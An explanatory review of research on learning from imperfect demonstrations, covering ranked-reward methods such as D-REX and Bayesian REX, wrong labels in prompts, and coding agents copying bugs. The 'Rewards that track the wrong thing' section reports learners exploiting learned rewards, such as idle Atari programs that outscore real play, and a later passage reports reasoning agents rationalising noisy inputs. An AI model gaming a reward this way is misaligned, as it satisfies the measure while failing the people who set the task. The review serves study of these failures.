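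This approach assumes that more noise means worse behavior, so the learned reward tends to be higher for features of the game that become rarer as noise increases. Features that are equally common at every noise level tend to have little effect on the reward.

Brown and colleagues support the assumption with a simplified calculation. Let q be the probability that the clone takes the best action. If there are many possible actions, the expected number of wrong actions in T steps is about

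T × (1 − q(1 − ε)).

For 20 steps and q = 0.9, this gives 2 wrong actions without noise, 11 at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 1. In the experiments, performance did fall fairly steadily as noise increased.

The calculation also assumes that q is the same in every state, which isn't true of someone with a consistent false belief. Suppose the expense form offers ten categories and the employee always wrongly chooses Miscellaneous. Her clone never chooses the right category without noise, but at ε = 0.5 it chooses the right one 5% of the time and Miscellaneous 55% of the time. Noise therefore slightly improves this step. But D-REX ranks the noisier attempts lower, so the learned reward will tend to favor Miscellaneous. The ranking of whole claims may still be correct, because noise makes the other steps worse.

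D-REX treats whatever the demonstrator does consistently as intended, so it preserves the saved draft and removes occasional slips, but it also reinforces regular mistakes. This follows from how the method works, though Brown and colleagues don't test a case like this.

#### A condition for beating the demonstrator

D-REX's inventors also prove when a learned reward is good enough. Their theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The learner is sure to beat the demonstrations' average if

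best possible return − demonstrations' average return > f + 2e/(1 − γ).

Here, e is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor. The term f is the largest difference between the learner's behavior and the best behavior in how much of any one feature they accumulate.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and no state is worth more than 1, so the highest possible return is 100. If the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01 and the learner's behavior matches the best behavior (f = 0), the guarantee requires the demonstrator to fall short of the best return by more than 2. If the reward is off by 0.5 in even one state, the shortfall must be more than 100, which makes the guarantee useless. Improvement is easier to guarantee over a poor demonstrator than over a good one, because there is more room to improve.

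They also show why rankings help so much. In a simplified model, each randomly chosen comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so ten comparisons eliminate 99.9% of them. This requires the comparisons to match the true reward, and a ranking generated with noise may not.

#### Successors

Several successors to D-REX keep its main assumption, that more noise makes a policy perform worse, and rank attempts by noise. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) also uses how different two noisy policies are as a clue to how much better one attempt is than another. It describes a 2021 study of SSRR, an earlier successor that fits a curve to the relation between noise and performance. That study found that the improvement came mainly from assuming that more noise is worse,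 not from the shape of the curve.

Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, check that assumption against results. Their method discards any pair in which the less noisy attempt has a lower score or a worse outcome. It also compares whole attempts, because short stretches of a long task may belong to different subtasks and so can't be sensibly compared. They designed it for contests such as capture-the-flag, where a player's position can get worse. D-REX tends to learn a reward that only rises during an attempt, so it represents these setbacks badly. In simulated capture-the-flag, their method clearly outperformed the earlier ones, and they also ran a learned policy on robot boats.

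Reinforcement learning on the learned reward usually requires a lot of practice. The Atari programs trained on 50 million frames per game, and an office couldn't allow that much practice on its real finance site. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from a ranking of some recorded attempts, then uses it to label a whole log of past behavior. The learner can then train on the log instead of practicing, but what it learns depends on what the log contains.

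### Keeping many possible rewards

Several reward functions can fit the same ranking, but T-REX returns only one. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian REX, which samples many reward functions, each in proportion to how well it explains the ranking. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does this with the noisily rational formula, but it has to solve the whole task again for each reward function, which could take more than ten hours for an Atari game. Bayesian REX only has to add up rewards over the recorded attempts, and it drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

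Brown and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random grids of 36 squares. They generated poor demonstrations from random moves and ranked them by the true reward. The table shows the average policy loss, which is how far the learned behavior's return falls below the best possible return.

| Demonstrations | Method | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, ranked | Ordinary Bayesian | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
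| Poor, ranked | Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Optimal | Ordinary Bayesian | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Optimal | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

With five poor demonstrations, the loss was 0.393 for Bayesian REX and 3.319 for the ordinary method. More demonstrations barely helped the ordinary method, because it couldn't use the ranking and treated random wandering as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

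This comparison put the ordinary method at a disadvantage because Brown and colleagues set β in the noisily rational formula to 50, which describes an almost perfect demonstrator. They also tried a fairer version that labeled the best of 20 demonstrations good and the worst bad. Its lowest loss was 0.843, still far above 0.006.

The ordinary method did better when the demonstrations were optimal. Bayesian REX had no ranking to learn from, so it could only compare the demonstrations with random behavior. An office with a few trusted claims and no poor ones would therefore have little reason to use Bayesian REX.

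*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also studies the whole set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations. It starts from a stated limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behavior.

### Rewards that track the wrong thing

In the example of the ranked expense claims, suppose the claims with one, two and three correct fields also took one, two and three minutes. A reward of 1 point per minute then has exactly the same loss as a reward of 1 point per correct field. Because accuracy and time always rose together, a learner can't tell from these claims which reward is right. If it optimized the per-minute reward, it would keep the form open for as long as possible.

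*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion and compares it to a known failure in the game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so programs can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

Something similar happened in the Atari experiments, because good players usually survive longer. In Pong, T-REX's learned reward favored long games without a clear winner. Early versions of D-REX sometimes learned to sit at the start screen and collect a small reward for each moment that passed. Its inventors fixed this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last, which gave the learner information about the task that wasn't in the demonstrations.

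They also trained programs that received one point for every step they survived. These programs beat the best demonstration given to D-REX in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert without learning anything from it. D-REX outscored these programs in every game except Pong, so its reward reflected more than survival. Still, beating the demonstrator in those three games is weak evidence that a method has inferred what the demonstrator wanted.

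The clearest failure comes from Bayesian REX in Beam Rider, a spaceship shooting game, where Brown and colleagues evaluated a program that never does anything. Under the average learned reward, its predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four programs that played. The idle program actually scored 0, and the best player scored about 2,587. The idle program's predicted return was higher because it lasted 99,994 steps, until the game timed out, while the best player lasted about 2,965.

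Because Bayesian REX keeps many reward functions, it can also produce a cautious estimate, the return that a program would exceed under 95% of them. This estimate was −1,557 for the idle program and 31.5 for the best player. The reward functions gave very different values to doing nothing for so long, which exposed the problem.

This check isn't reliable, however. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the idle program had a high cautious estimate as well as a high average. In Breakout, the check wrongly flagged a program that scored 401 points, far more than the best demonstration's 32. Its cautious estimate was −370, below that of an idle program that never released the ball. Nobody had demonstrated play at that level, so some of the reward functions that fit the ranking gave it a very low value. The method couldn't tell a real improvement from an exploit from the demonstrations alone.

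Ranking a few more recordings fixed both cases. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one recording of the good program, ranked above the demonstrations, and one of the idle program, ranked below them. The good program's cautious estimate rose to 289 and the idle program's fell to −13.5. In Seaquest, adding one recording of doing nothing was enough. But someone had to judge the new behavior, and that person could only rank the exploits they knew about.

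Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such failures systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The failures got worse when irrelevant features happened to accompany good attempts, when the stated preferences contained errors, and when information was missing from the learner's view. Optimizing a wrong reward typically led the learner into situations unlike its training data, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes a similar criticism of T-REX and D-REX, which learn a reward and then optimize it without updating it.

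A learner that stays close to the demonstrations avoids most of these situations but is much less likely to outperform the demonstrator.

### When the controls limit the demonstrator

A demonstrator may know exactly how to do a task but be unable to show it. For example, someone steering a robot arm with a joystick may be able to move it along only one axis at a time, while the arm could move along all of them at once. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed a method for this case in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*. It assumes that the demonstrator reaches the right goal and acts as well as the controls allow.

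The method ignores the demonstrator's actions and learns how close each state is to the goal. A state k steps before the end of a demonstration gets a value of δᵏ, where δ is slightly less than 1. With δ = 0.9, the goal has a value of 1 and a state ten steps earlier has a value of about 0.35. The robot's reward for each move is the increase in this value.

An earlier version of this idea gave a value of 0 to states outside the demonstrations, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts. Li and colleagues fill in some of these values. They run the network several times with random parts switched off and trust its estimate for a state if the results barely change. If the robot leaves one trusted state and later reaches another, they give the states in between evenly spaced distances from the goal. For example, if the robot gets from ten steps away to two steps away in four moves, the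 three states in between count as eight, six and four steps away.

In a simple grid, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and went around the edge. The robot could also move diagonally, and of the methods tested, only this one found the diagonal shortcut. In a simulated maze, the demonstrator used at most a tenth of the available acceleration. Robots trained with the method always reached the goal, while behavior cloning succeeded 12% of the time. The filled-in values contributed less here, since the new version averaged 100 steps and the earlier one 113.

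A policy cloned from joystick demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object with a real robot arm, while the new method took 12. SSRR, a successor to D-REX that also ranks attempts by noise, failed to learn a successful policy from constrained demonstrations.

These results show that a learner can go beyond a demonstrator's physical limits if those limits are known to be the problem. The method cannot check this, and it also needs a clearly defined goal state. Suppose the goal is a page confirming that the employee has submitted the expense claim. Like a progress score, the method would treat saving a draft as a delay, and it would skip the receipt for the same reason. The office could make the receipt part of the goal, but not the draft, which doesn't show on the final page.

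## Wrong labels in a prompt's examples

A language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, called in-context examples, without further training. Research on errors in these examples has mostly used classification, where each example pairs a short text with a label.

Suppose an employee wants a model to sort expenses into Meals and Travel, and gives it four examples. Three have the obvious label, but the fourth labels a restaurant bill from a business trip Travel. She may have typed the wrong label, or the office may count meals on a trip as travel. The model should ignore the example in the first case and follow it in the second. The prompt contains only her finished text, without any pauses or corrections that might show which case applies.

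### What an ideal reader would infer

The simplest new rule to analyze is a complete reversal, in which every meal counts as Travel and every journey as Meals. Assume that the writer gets 10% of labels wrong whichever task she has in mind, and that 1% of such prompts use the reversed task. If k of the n labels look wrong by the ordinary meaning, Bayes' rule gives

odds of the ordinary task = (0.99/0.01) × (0.9/0.1)ⁿ⁻²ᵏ = 99 × 9ⁿ⁻²ᵏ.

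Each label that fits the ordinary meaning multiplies the odds by 9, and each one that conflicts with it divides them by 9. With four examples, the results are:

| Labels that look wrong | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | about 650,000 to 1 for the ordinary task |
| 1 of 4 | about 8,000 to 1 for the ordinary task |
| 2 of 4 | 99 to 1 for the ordinary task |
| 3 of 4 | 1.2 to 1 for the ordinary task |
| 4 of 4 | about 66 to 1 for the reversed task |

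An ideal reader therefore treats one wrong label as an error, but four wrong labels out of four as a sign of a new rule. This depends on the assumed error rate. If the reader assumes that the writer gets 30% of her labels wrong, the ordinary task is still about three times as likely as a new rule, even when all four labels are wrong.

The 8,000 to 1 figure applies only against a complete reversal. A rule that covers only some cases is much harder to exclude. Suppose the reader gives a 5% chance to the rule that meals on a trip count as Travel, and only the fourth example mentions a trip. That label raises the rule's probability to about 32%. A second example like it would make the rule the better explanation, by about 4 to 1. The reader still couldn't tell whether the office has this rule or the employee only believes it does.

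A model that has inferred the right task may still copy the writer's 10% error rate, as a behavior clone would, unless it always picks the most probable label.

### Random labels and flipped labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Other changes lowered scores more. With the usual way of scoring answers, for example, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the right set. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the type of text and the format.

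A year later, *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reported that some models follow wrong labels closely. Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples per class with the labels flipped, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". They scored answers against the correct labels, so accuracy below 50% on these two-way tasks shows that a model is following the flipped ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped labels. Smaller models' accuracy barely changed and often stayed above 50%.

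Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, weakened the effect. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, but none of their instruction-tuned versions fell below chance. The tuned versions relied more on what the label words normally mean. They could still learn from examples, since they were better than the untuned models at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar".

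These results conflict less than they seem to, because random labels and flipped labels are different evidence. If 8 of 16 labels are wrong, the right and wrong ones cancel out, and an ideal reader's odds stay at 99 to 1 for the ordinary task. If all 16 are wrong, the odds are about 19 trillion to 1 for the reversed task. A model that uses the labels sensibly could therefore show only small losses when they are random.

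The cancellation isn't exact in every prompt. About 23% of prompts with 16 random two-way labels contain at least ten wrong ones. A reader certain that the error rate is 10% would then conclude that the task is reversed. A more careful reader would also consider that the labels were random. Ten wrong labels in 16 are about 44 times more likely under random labeling than under a reversal, so this reader can rely on what the words normally mean.

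Min and colleagues also made every label wrong. Most of their models then clearly differed from the ideal reader, who would have switched to the reversed task in two-way tasks. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels:

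- They measured accuracy, which can stay the same while the model becomes much less confident.
- They used 16 examples, and the harm grows with more.
- Only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more.
- On some tasks, the models may have been close to guessing anyway, which left little to lose.

Kossen and colleagues found that, on tasks the models could do, random labels in the examples almost always lowered the probability that models gave to the correct label. They also had models identify which of two authors had written a private message. No model could have learned the answers from its training data, yet nearly all did better than chance, so they must have learned from the labels.

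### Where models depart from the ideal reader

Kossen and colleagues also tested flipped labels, adding examples until the prompt was full. Their models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, partly learned the reversed task. But the models' confidence plateaued below what they reached with ordinary labels, and more examples seemed unlikely to close the gap. Label noise can't explain this, since it would limit confidence equally for both tasks.

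The order of the examples mattered too. When the labels switched between ordinary and flipped halfway through the prompt, in either direction, the models favored the kind they had seen last. The calculation above ignores order because it assumes that one rule holds throughout. A reader who thinks the writer might change her mind or correct herself has a reason to trust later examples more. Whatever the cause, an error just before the new case is likely to do more harm than one at the start.

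More recent small models still switch more slowly than the calculation implies they should. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave flipped labels to eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows three of these models' accuracy on film reviews, scored by the labels' ordinary meaning, next to the odds for a reader who assumes a 10% error rate and a 1% prior for a reversal.

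| Flipped examples | Ideal reader | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 to 1 for ordinary | 78.5% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 for ordinary | 83.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% |
| 4 | 66 to 1 for reversed | 66.4% | 68.6% | 84.8% |
| 8 | about 435,000 to 1 for reversed | 37.4% | 47.4% | 81.6% |

With eight correct examples, the base Llama model scored 91.9%. With eight examples whose labels were flipped, it scored 37.4%, so it gave the reversed answer in most cases. Gemma 3 4B's score hardly changed. The prompts contained an ordinary instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which is evidence against a reversal, so it is reasonable for a model to keep giving unreversed answers to some extent.

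Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't adopt a flipped meaning, mainly because the models' "semantic override rate" was zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Those labels always differ, so any model would score zero. The accuracy figures support the weaker conclusion that small models adopt a reversal slowly and incompletely, and that they differ a lot from one another.

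Two other 2025 papers support this. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* scored answers against the flipped labels and found that even models with about 1.2 billion parameters scored higher as they saw more flipped examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* used a three-label financial task and modeled the process as gradual belief updating. Its predictions of how far a language model would follow the flipped labels correlated at 0.96 with the model's behavior. The language model needed many more examples to adopt flipped labels than a persona.

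Whether a model follows reversed labels evidently depends on how it was trained as well as on its size. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell below chance on film reviews, though the tasks and numbers of examples differed.

### What happens inside the network

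A model may process the right answer internally and still give the wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested this on 11 models and 14 datasets, with up to 40 examples in the prompt. A language model processes its prompt in layers, each of which adds to an internal state. They applied the model's final readout to the state after each layer to see which label the model would choose if it stopped there.

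In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false labels, but at a certain depth the two diverged sharply. For GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. In the later layers, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with false ones.

The later attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, caused much of this fall in GPT-J. When Halawi and colleagues switched off all of the model's attention heads after layer 16, accuracy with false labels rose from 37.4% to 47.6%, while accuracy with correct labels dropped only from 65.5% to 64.5%. Switching off the other main components of the later layers barely helped. Switching off later attention heads raised GPT2-XL's accuracy by about four points but slightly lowered GPT-NeoX's.

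They then looked for individual heads that do the copying. In a toy task, the examples gave vegetables the label "sport". When the model reached a new vegetable, certain heads attended to the labels after earlier vegetables and made "sport" more likely. The five heads that best fitted this pattern make up about 1% of GPT-J's total. Switching them off narrowed the gap between accuracy with correct examples and accuracy with false ones by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. Switching off five random heads had little effect.

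Halawi and colleagues call these "false induction heads", but their copying is harmful only if the labels are errors. If the writer really wanted vegetables labeled "sport", the same heads would be doing useful work. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a similar mechanism behind ordinary learning in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The labels there were often invented words, so a model could get them right only by using the examples:

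1. About twenty heads in the middle layers attach information about each sentence's class to the label that follows it.
2. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the matching labels.

When the labels are ordinary words such as "positive", the same type of attention head accounts for the examples' influence on the answer, while the influence of the words' meanings comes from elsewhere in the network. These heads therefore look up a wrong label just as they would a correct one. Switching them off might protect a model from typing errors in the labels, but would also make the model worse at learning a new rule.

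*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found the same late reversal when all eight examples carried a single label. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of items right when the correct answer was the other label. In Llama 3.2 1B, the readout favored the right answer almost every time at layers 9 to 11, but never at layer 14. The reversal may not be an error, because a reader who has seen "cat" eight times may reasonably infer that the answer is always "cat".

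Liu argues that the models simply retrieve labels from the prompt. The main evidence is that the models gave the sensible answer a probability below 0.2% after eight examples labeled with assorted nonsense words. But an ideal reader would also expect another nonsense word after eight of them, so this test doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

### Worked reasoning that contains errors

Some prompts include examples that show the reasoning behind each answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, put two kinds of error into such examples. One version had correct reasoning but a wrong final answer, and the other had a correct answer but faulty reasoning, such as swapped plus and minus signs. The tasks were school arithmetic, questions about dates, and tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

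Neither kind of error made much difference with four or five examples, but with 40, either kind cut accuracy on arithmetic and dates by about half. Earlier studies had found faulty reasoning nearly harmless, but they used only a few examples.

The coin task turned out differently because its errors followed a rule. Yang and colleagues made the false answers by swapping "yes" and "no", and an 8-billion-parameter model learned to give the opposite answer. In arithmetic, they replaced the answers with random numbers, which follow no rule, so the examples disrupted the model without teaching it another task. Faulty reasoning followed by correct answers did little harm on the coin task, which had only two possible answers.

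Correct examples can also lower a model's accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added distracting material to eight logic examples and shuffled their premises, but kept the reasoning and answers correct. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. Stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their usual performance. A drop in accuracy after someone adds errors to a prompt may therefore come partly from distracting material.

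### Current models

Most of these results come from older or smaller models. A search found no tests of flipped or randomly wrong labels on current frontier or reasoning models.

The closest test reverses the problem by pairing reliable examples with an instruction that may be wrong. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) gave models a few numbers that varied around a hidden average, with a standard deviation of 60, and asked for the next one. They also described the hidden average in the prompt, for example as coming from a distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. They warned the models that this description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the average could be any whole number from 100 to 999.

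If the first number is 710, an ideal reader's trust in that description falls from 90% to about 19%. A reader that always keeps its trust at 90% benefits little from the description, because the occasional wrong one does so much harm.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the value of a description by how many extra numbers a model would need to do equally well without it. A description with a 10% chance of being wrong was worth 5.0 numbers to the ideal reader and 0.3 to a reader that never revised its trust. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal reader when they could reason before answering. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached about two thirds of that value. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 got a value of only about 1.

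This suggests that a recent model with reasoning could also weigh wrong labels well, if the prompt states how common they are and what they would look like. Ordinary prompts state neither. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested tool-using agents with noisy information and found that reasoning models were less robust than others in most scenarios. They often built plausible-looking arguments that made the noise seem rational. With a mislabeled restaurant bill, the equivalent would be inventing a rule to explain a typing error.

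### Stating the rule or the error rate

If the unusual labels are intentional, the writer can say so in the prompt, but this isn't always enough. Kossen and colleagues found that telling their models the labels were flipped helped when there were few examples but made no difference when there were many.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, works better. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, using a task of deciding whether a walking route returns to its start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Gemma 2 27B struggled with only in-context examples, and fine-tuning helped considerably. The best results came from fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples. Telling the model that all the answers were flipped, during both training and use, improved the results further.

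Fine-tuning is the wrong remedy for accidental errors because it can teach the model to repeat them, and flawed training data can have effects beyond the task itself. The findings above suggest stating the likely error rate, letting the model reason, and putting the most carefully checked examples last. Adding more unchecked examples could make things worse if their errors follow a pattern or if nearly all of them are wrong, as in the arithmetic test.

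An office could also have a model label each example separately, without showing it the others, and compare its labels with the employee's. If all four labels differ, she probably has a different rule in mind and should state it. If only the label for the restaurant bill differs, she may have made a typing error or be using a rule about meals on trips, and asking her is the quickest way to find out.

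## Buggy code and earlier errors in a model's context

The office's rules determine whether a restaurant bill from a trip belongs under Travel, and the prompt may not contain those rules. Code is easier to check, because a researcher can run the finished program on tests that represent what the programmer wanted. A model that receives an unfinished program with a bug can carry on as if the code were right, work around the bug in the code it adds, or repair the bug. If the finished program fails the tests because of the bug, the model carried on as if the code were right. If the program passes, the researcher can look at the faulty line to see whether the model repaired the bug or worked around it.

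### One minus sign under two descriptions

This function, adapted from a standard test problem, checks whether an account balance ever falls below zero:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
        if balance < 0:
            return True
    return False
```

Suppose the description says that positive numbers are deposits. The function should then return False for the list [1, 2], but it calculates a balance of −1 after the first deposit and returns True, so the minus sign in the fourth line is a bug. If the description instead says that positive numbers are amounts spent, True is the right answer, and changing the sign would break a working program.

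Suppose a model receives only the first four lines, with the description about deposits. If it writes `balance < 0` next, it continues the bug. If it writes `balance > 0`, it works around the bug, because every balance has the wrong sign. If it changes `-=` to `+=`, it repairs the bug.

### Completing code with a reversed operator

OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early code-writing model, reported that prompts with subtle bugs led to worse code. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They call a small change to the start of a program a potential bug if an ending that used to work no longer does. The bug is only potential because a different ending might still work, as `balance > 0` does above.

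They took correct solutions to introductory problems, replaced an operator with its opposite, and kept the altered programs that failed at least one test. They then cut each program off somewhere after the altered operator, which gave them 1,896 unfinished programs. They built a second collection from pairs of programming contest submissions in which a contestant's first attempt failed and a slightly different one passed.

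The table shows how often programs completed by CodeGen-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, passed all the tests.

| Method | Reversed operator | Same code without the bug | Contest bug | Same code without the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the code as it is | 3.1% | 54.9% | 4.3% | 37.8% |
| Discard the code and start again | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Rewrite the most suspicious line, then complete | 24.9% | 49.6% | 7.2% | 37.0% |
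| Complete, then repair the whole program | 23.6% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 19.4% |

The model did worse with a buggy start than with no code at all. Repairing the code before or after completion recovered less than half of the loss from artificially reversed operators and very little of the loss from real contest bugs. The program that repaired finished code specialized in errors such as wrong operators, so it suited the artificial bugs better than the real ones. It also damaged many programs that had started out correct.

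Dinh and colleagues found the most suspicious line by looking for code that the model gave a much lower probability than it gave its own first choice. Like the scores used to filter demonstrations, this method detects what is unusual, which isn't always wrong. Lowering the threshold for suspicion from 0.9 to 0.3 reduced success on correct contest code from 37.0% to 14.6% and didn't improve success on buggy code.

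In about 90% of the failures, CodeGen-2B's usual completions hardly changed when the bug appeared, so they no longer fitted the code above them. The models in this study were small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail.

### Remembered bugs

A model can also produce a bug that isn't in its prompt, because it has seen the bug in training. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) used 546 bugs that programmers had since fixed in public Java projects. They gave each model the code before the faulty line and asked it to continue, so it couldn't copy that line from the prompt.

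GPT-4o reproduced the old bug exactly in 152 cases and the corrected line exactly in 151. GPT-4 did so in 59 and 67 cases, and the smaller Gemma 7B in 18 and 34. An earlier study, *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), found that Codex produced known one-statement bugs up to twice as often as the known correct code.

An exact match with the original bug suggests that the model memorized it but doesn't prove it. Guo and colleagues give an example in which the programmer wrote "p1" instead of "p2", an error a model could easily make independently. They also report similar patterns for bugs from 2021 to 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data. They judged completions by comparing text and ran no tests, so they would have misjudged a correct line that resembled neither the buggy nor the fixed version.

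Letting the seven models vote on the best completion didn't beat the best single model. As with the chess networks, voting doesn't help with shared errors, such as bugs that all the models learned from the same public code.

### Bugs copied from nearby code

A researcher can isolate copying by keeping the model and task the same and changing only the surrounding code. Memory then affects the model's output for both versions of the prompt, so it can't easily explain a difference between the outputs.

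Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, tested whether defects in commented-out code, which the computer skips, lead coding assistants to write more defects. They removed a defective passage from each of 1,000 Python files, put it back nearby as a comment, and asked the assistants Copilot and Cursor to fill the gap. The assistants wrote more defects than they did with no comment or with unrelated commented-out code. They often completed the defect even if the comment contained only its first half. Telling them to ignore the comment reduced defects by at most 21.84%. The assistants used models from 2024, and many of the defects only made code harder to maintain.

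Commenting out code is a bit like undoing it. The programmer may have rejected the code, but she may also have disabled it temporarily, so an assistant has some reason to consult it.

Newer agents copy flaws too. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill 20 gaps in real C and C++ projects. For each gap, they prepared two versions of the project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere had the necessary safety checks. When the similar code lacked these checks, the five agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote code without the target flaw 35.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91.0% to 42.0%.

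In a second test, the agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones that they didn't need for the task. Insecure neighbors lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbors, while secure neighbors raised it by 4.4. Flaws of a kind that didn't apply to the new application had little consistent effect, which suggests that the agents copied particular patterns rather than just becoming less careful.

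When Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the existing style, the gap on the C and C++ tasks grew to between 39 and 55 points. When they instead warned the agents about copying bugs or gave them a general reminder about security, the gap was still between 11 and 32 points. In the web test, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighboring code, so it seems to have made the agents rely less on existing code in general.

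The agents often knew enough to avoid these flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review their flawed code, they identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similarly flawed code in 76.5% of cases. They had treated the flaw as a convention of the project, much as a person might copy a useless step when opening a puzzle box.

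### Agents that build on their own bugs

An agent's bugs become part of the code it works on next. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 100 sequences, each of three real changes to a Python project. Agents did each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Every task began in a new session, so earlier errors could reach the agent only through the code.

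The agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. In one case, an agent succeeded with the developers' code but failed with its own because it reused its earlier faulty logic.

The loss came mainly from bugs. When an agent's earlier code passed all the tests for the previous tasks, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. When it failed some of them, the agents solved the new task 7.6 points less often, and only 1.9% of these attempts ended with every test passing. The agents couldn't see the tests and nobody had asked them to fix the old bugs, so the 1.9% measures how often they did so unprompted.

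### Earlier errors in the conversation

Errors can also accumulate in the conversation itself. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its accuracy per step declined as the task went on, and its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 steps.

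To find out whether earlier errors contributed to this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with prepared ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error couldn't lower the score just by making the running total wrong.

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Longer conversations reduced accuracy less in larger models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models treat their past answers somewhat like in-context examples, so a history of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

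The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons:

- These models had been through reinforcement learning, which rewards solving the task and may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern.
- The system deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each turn more independently.

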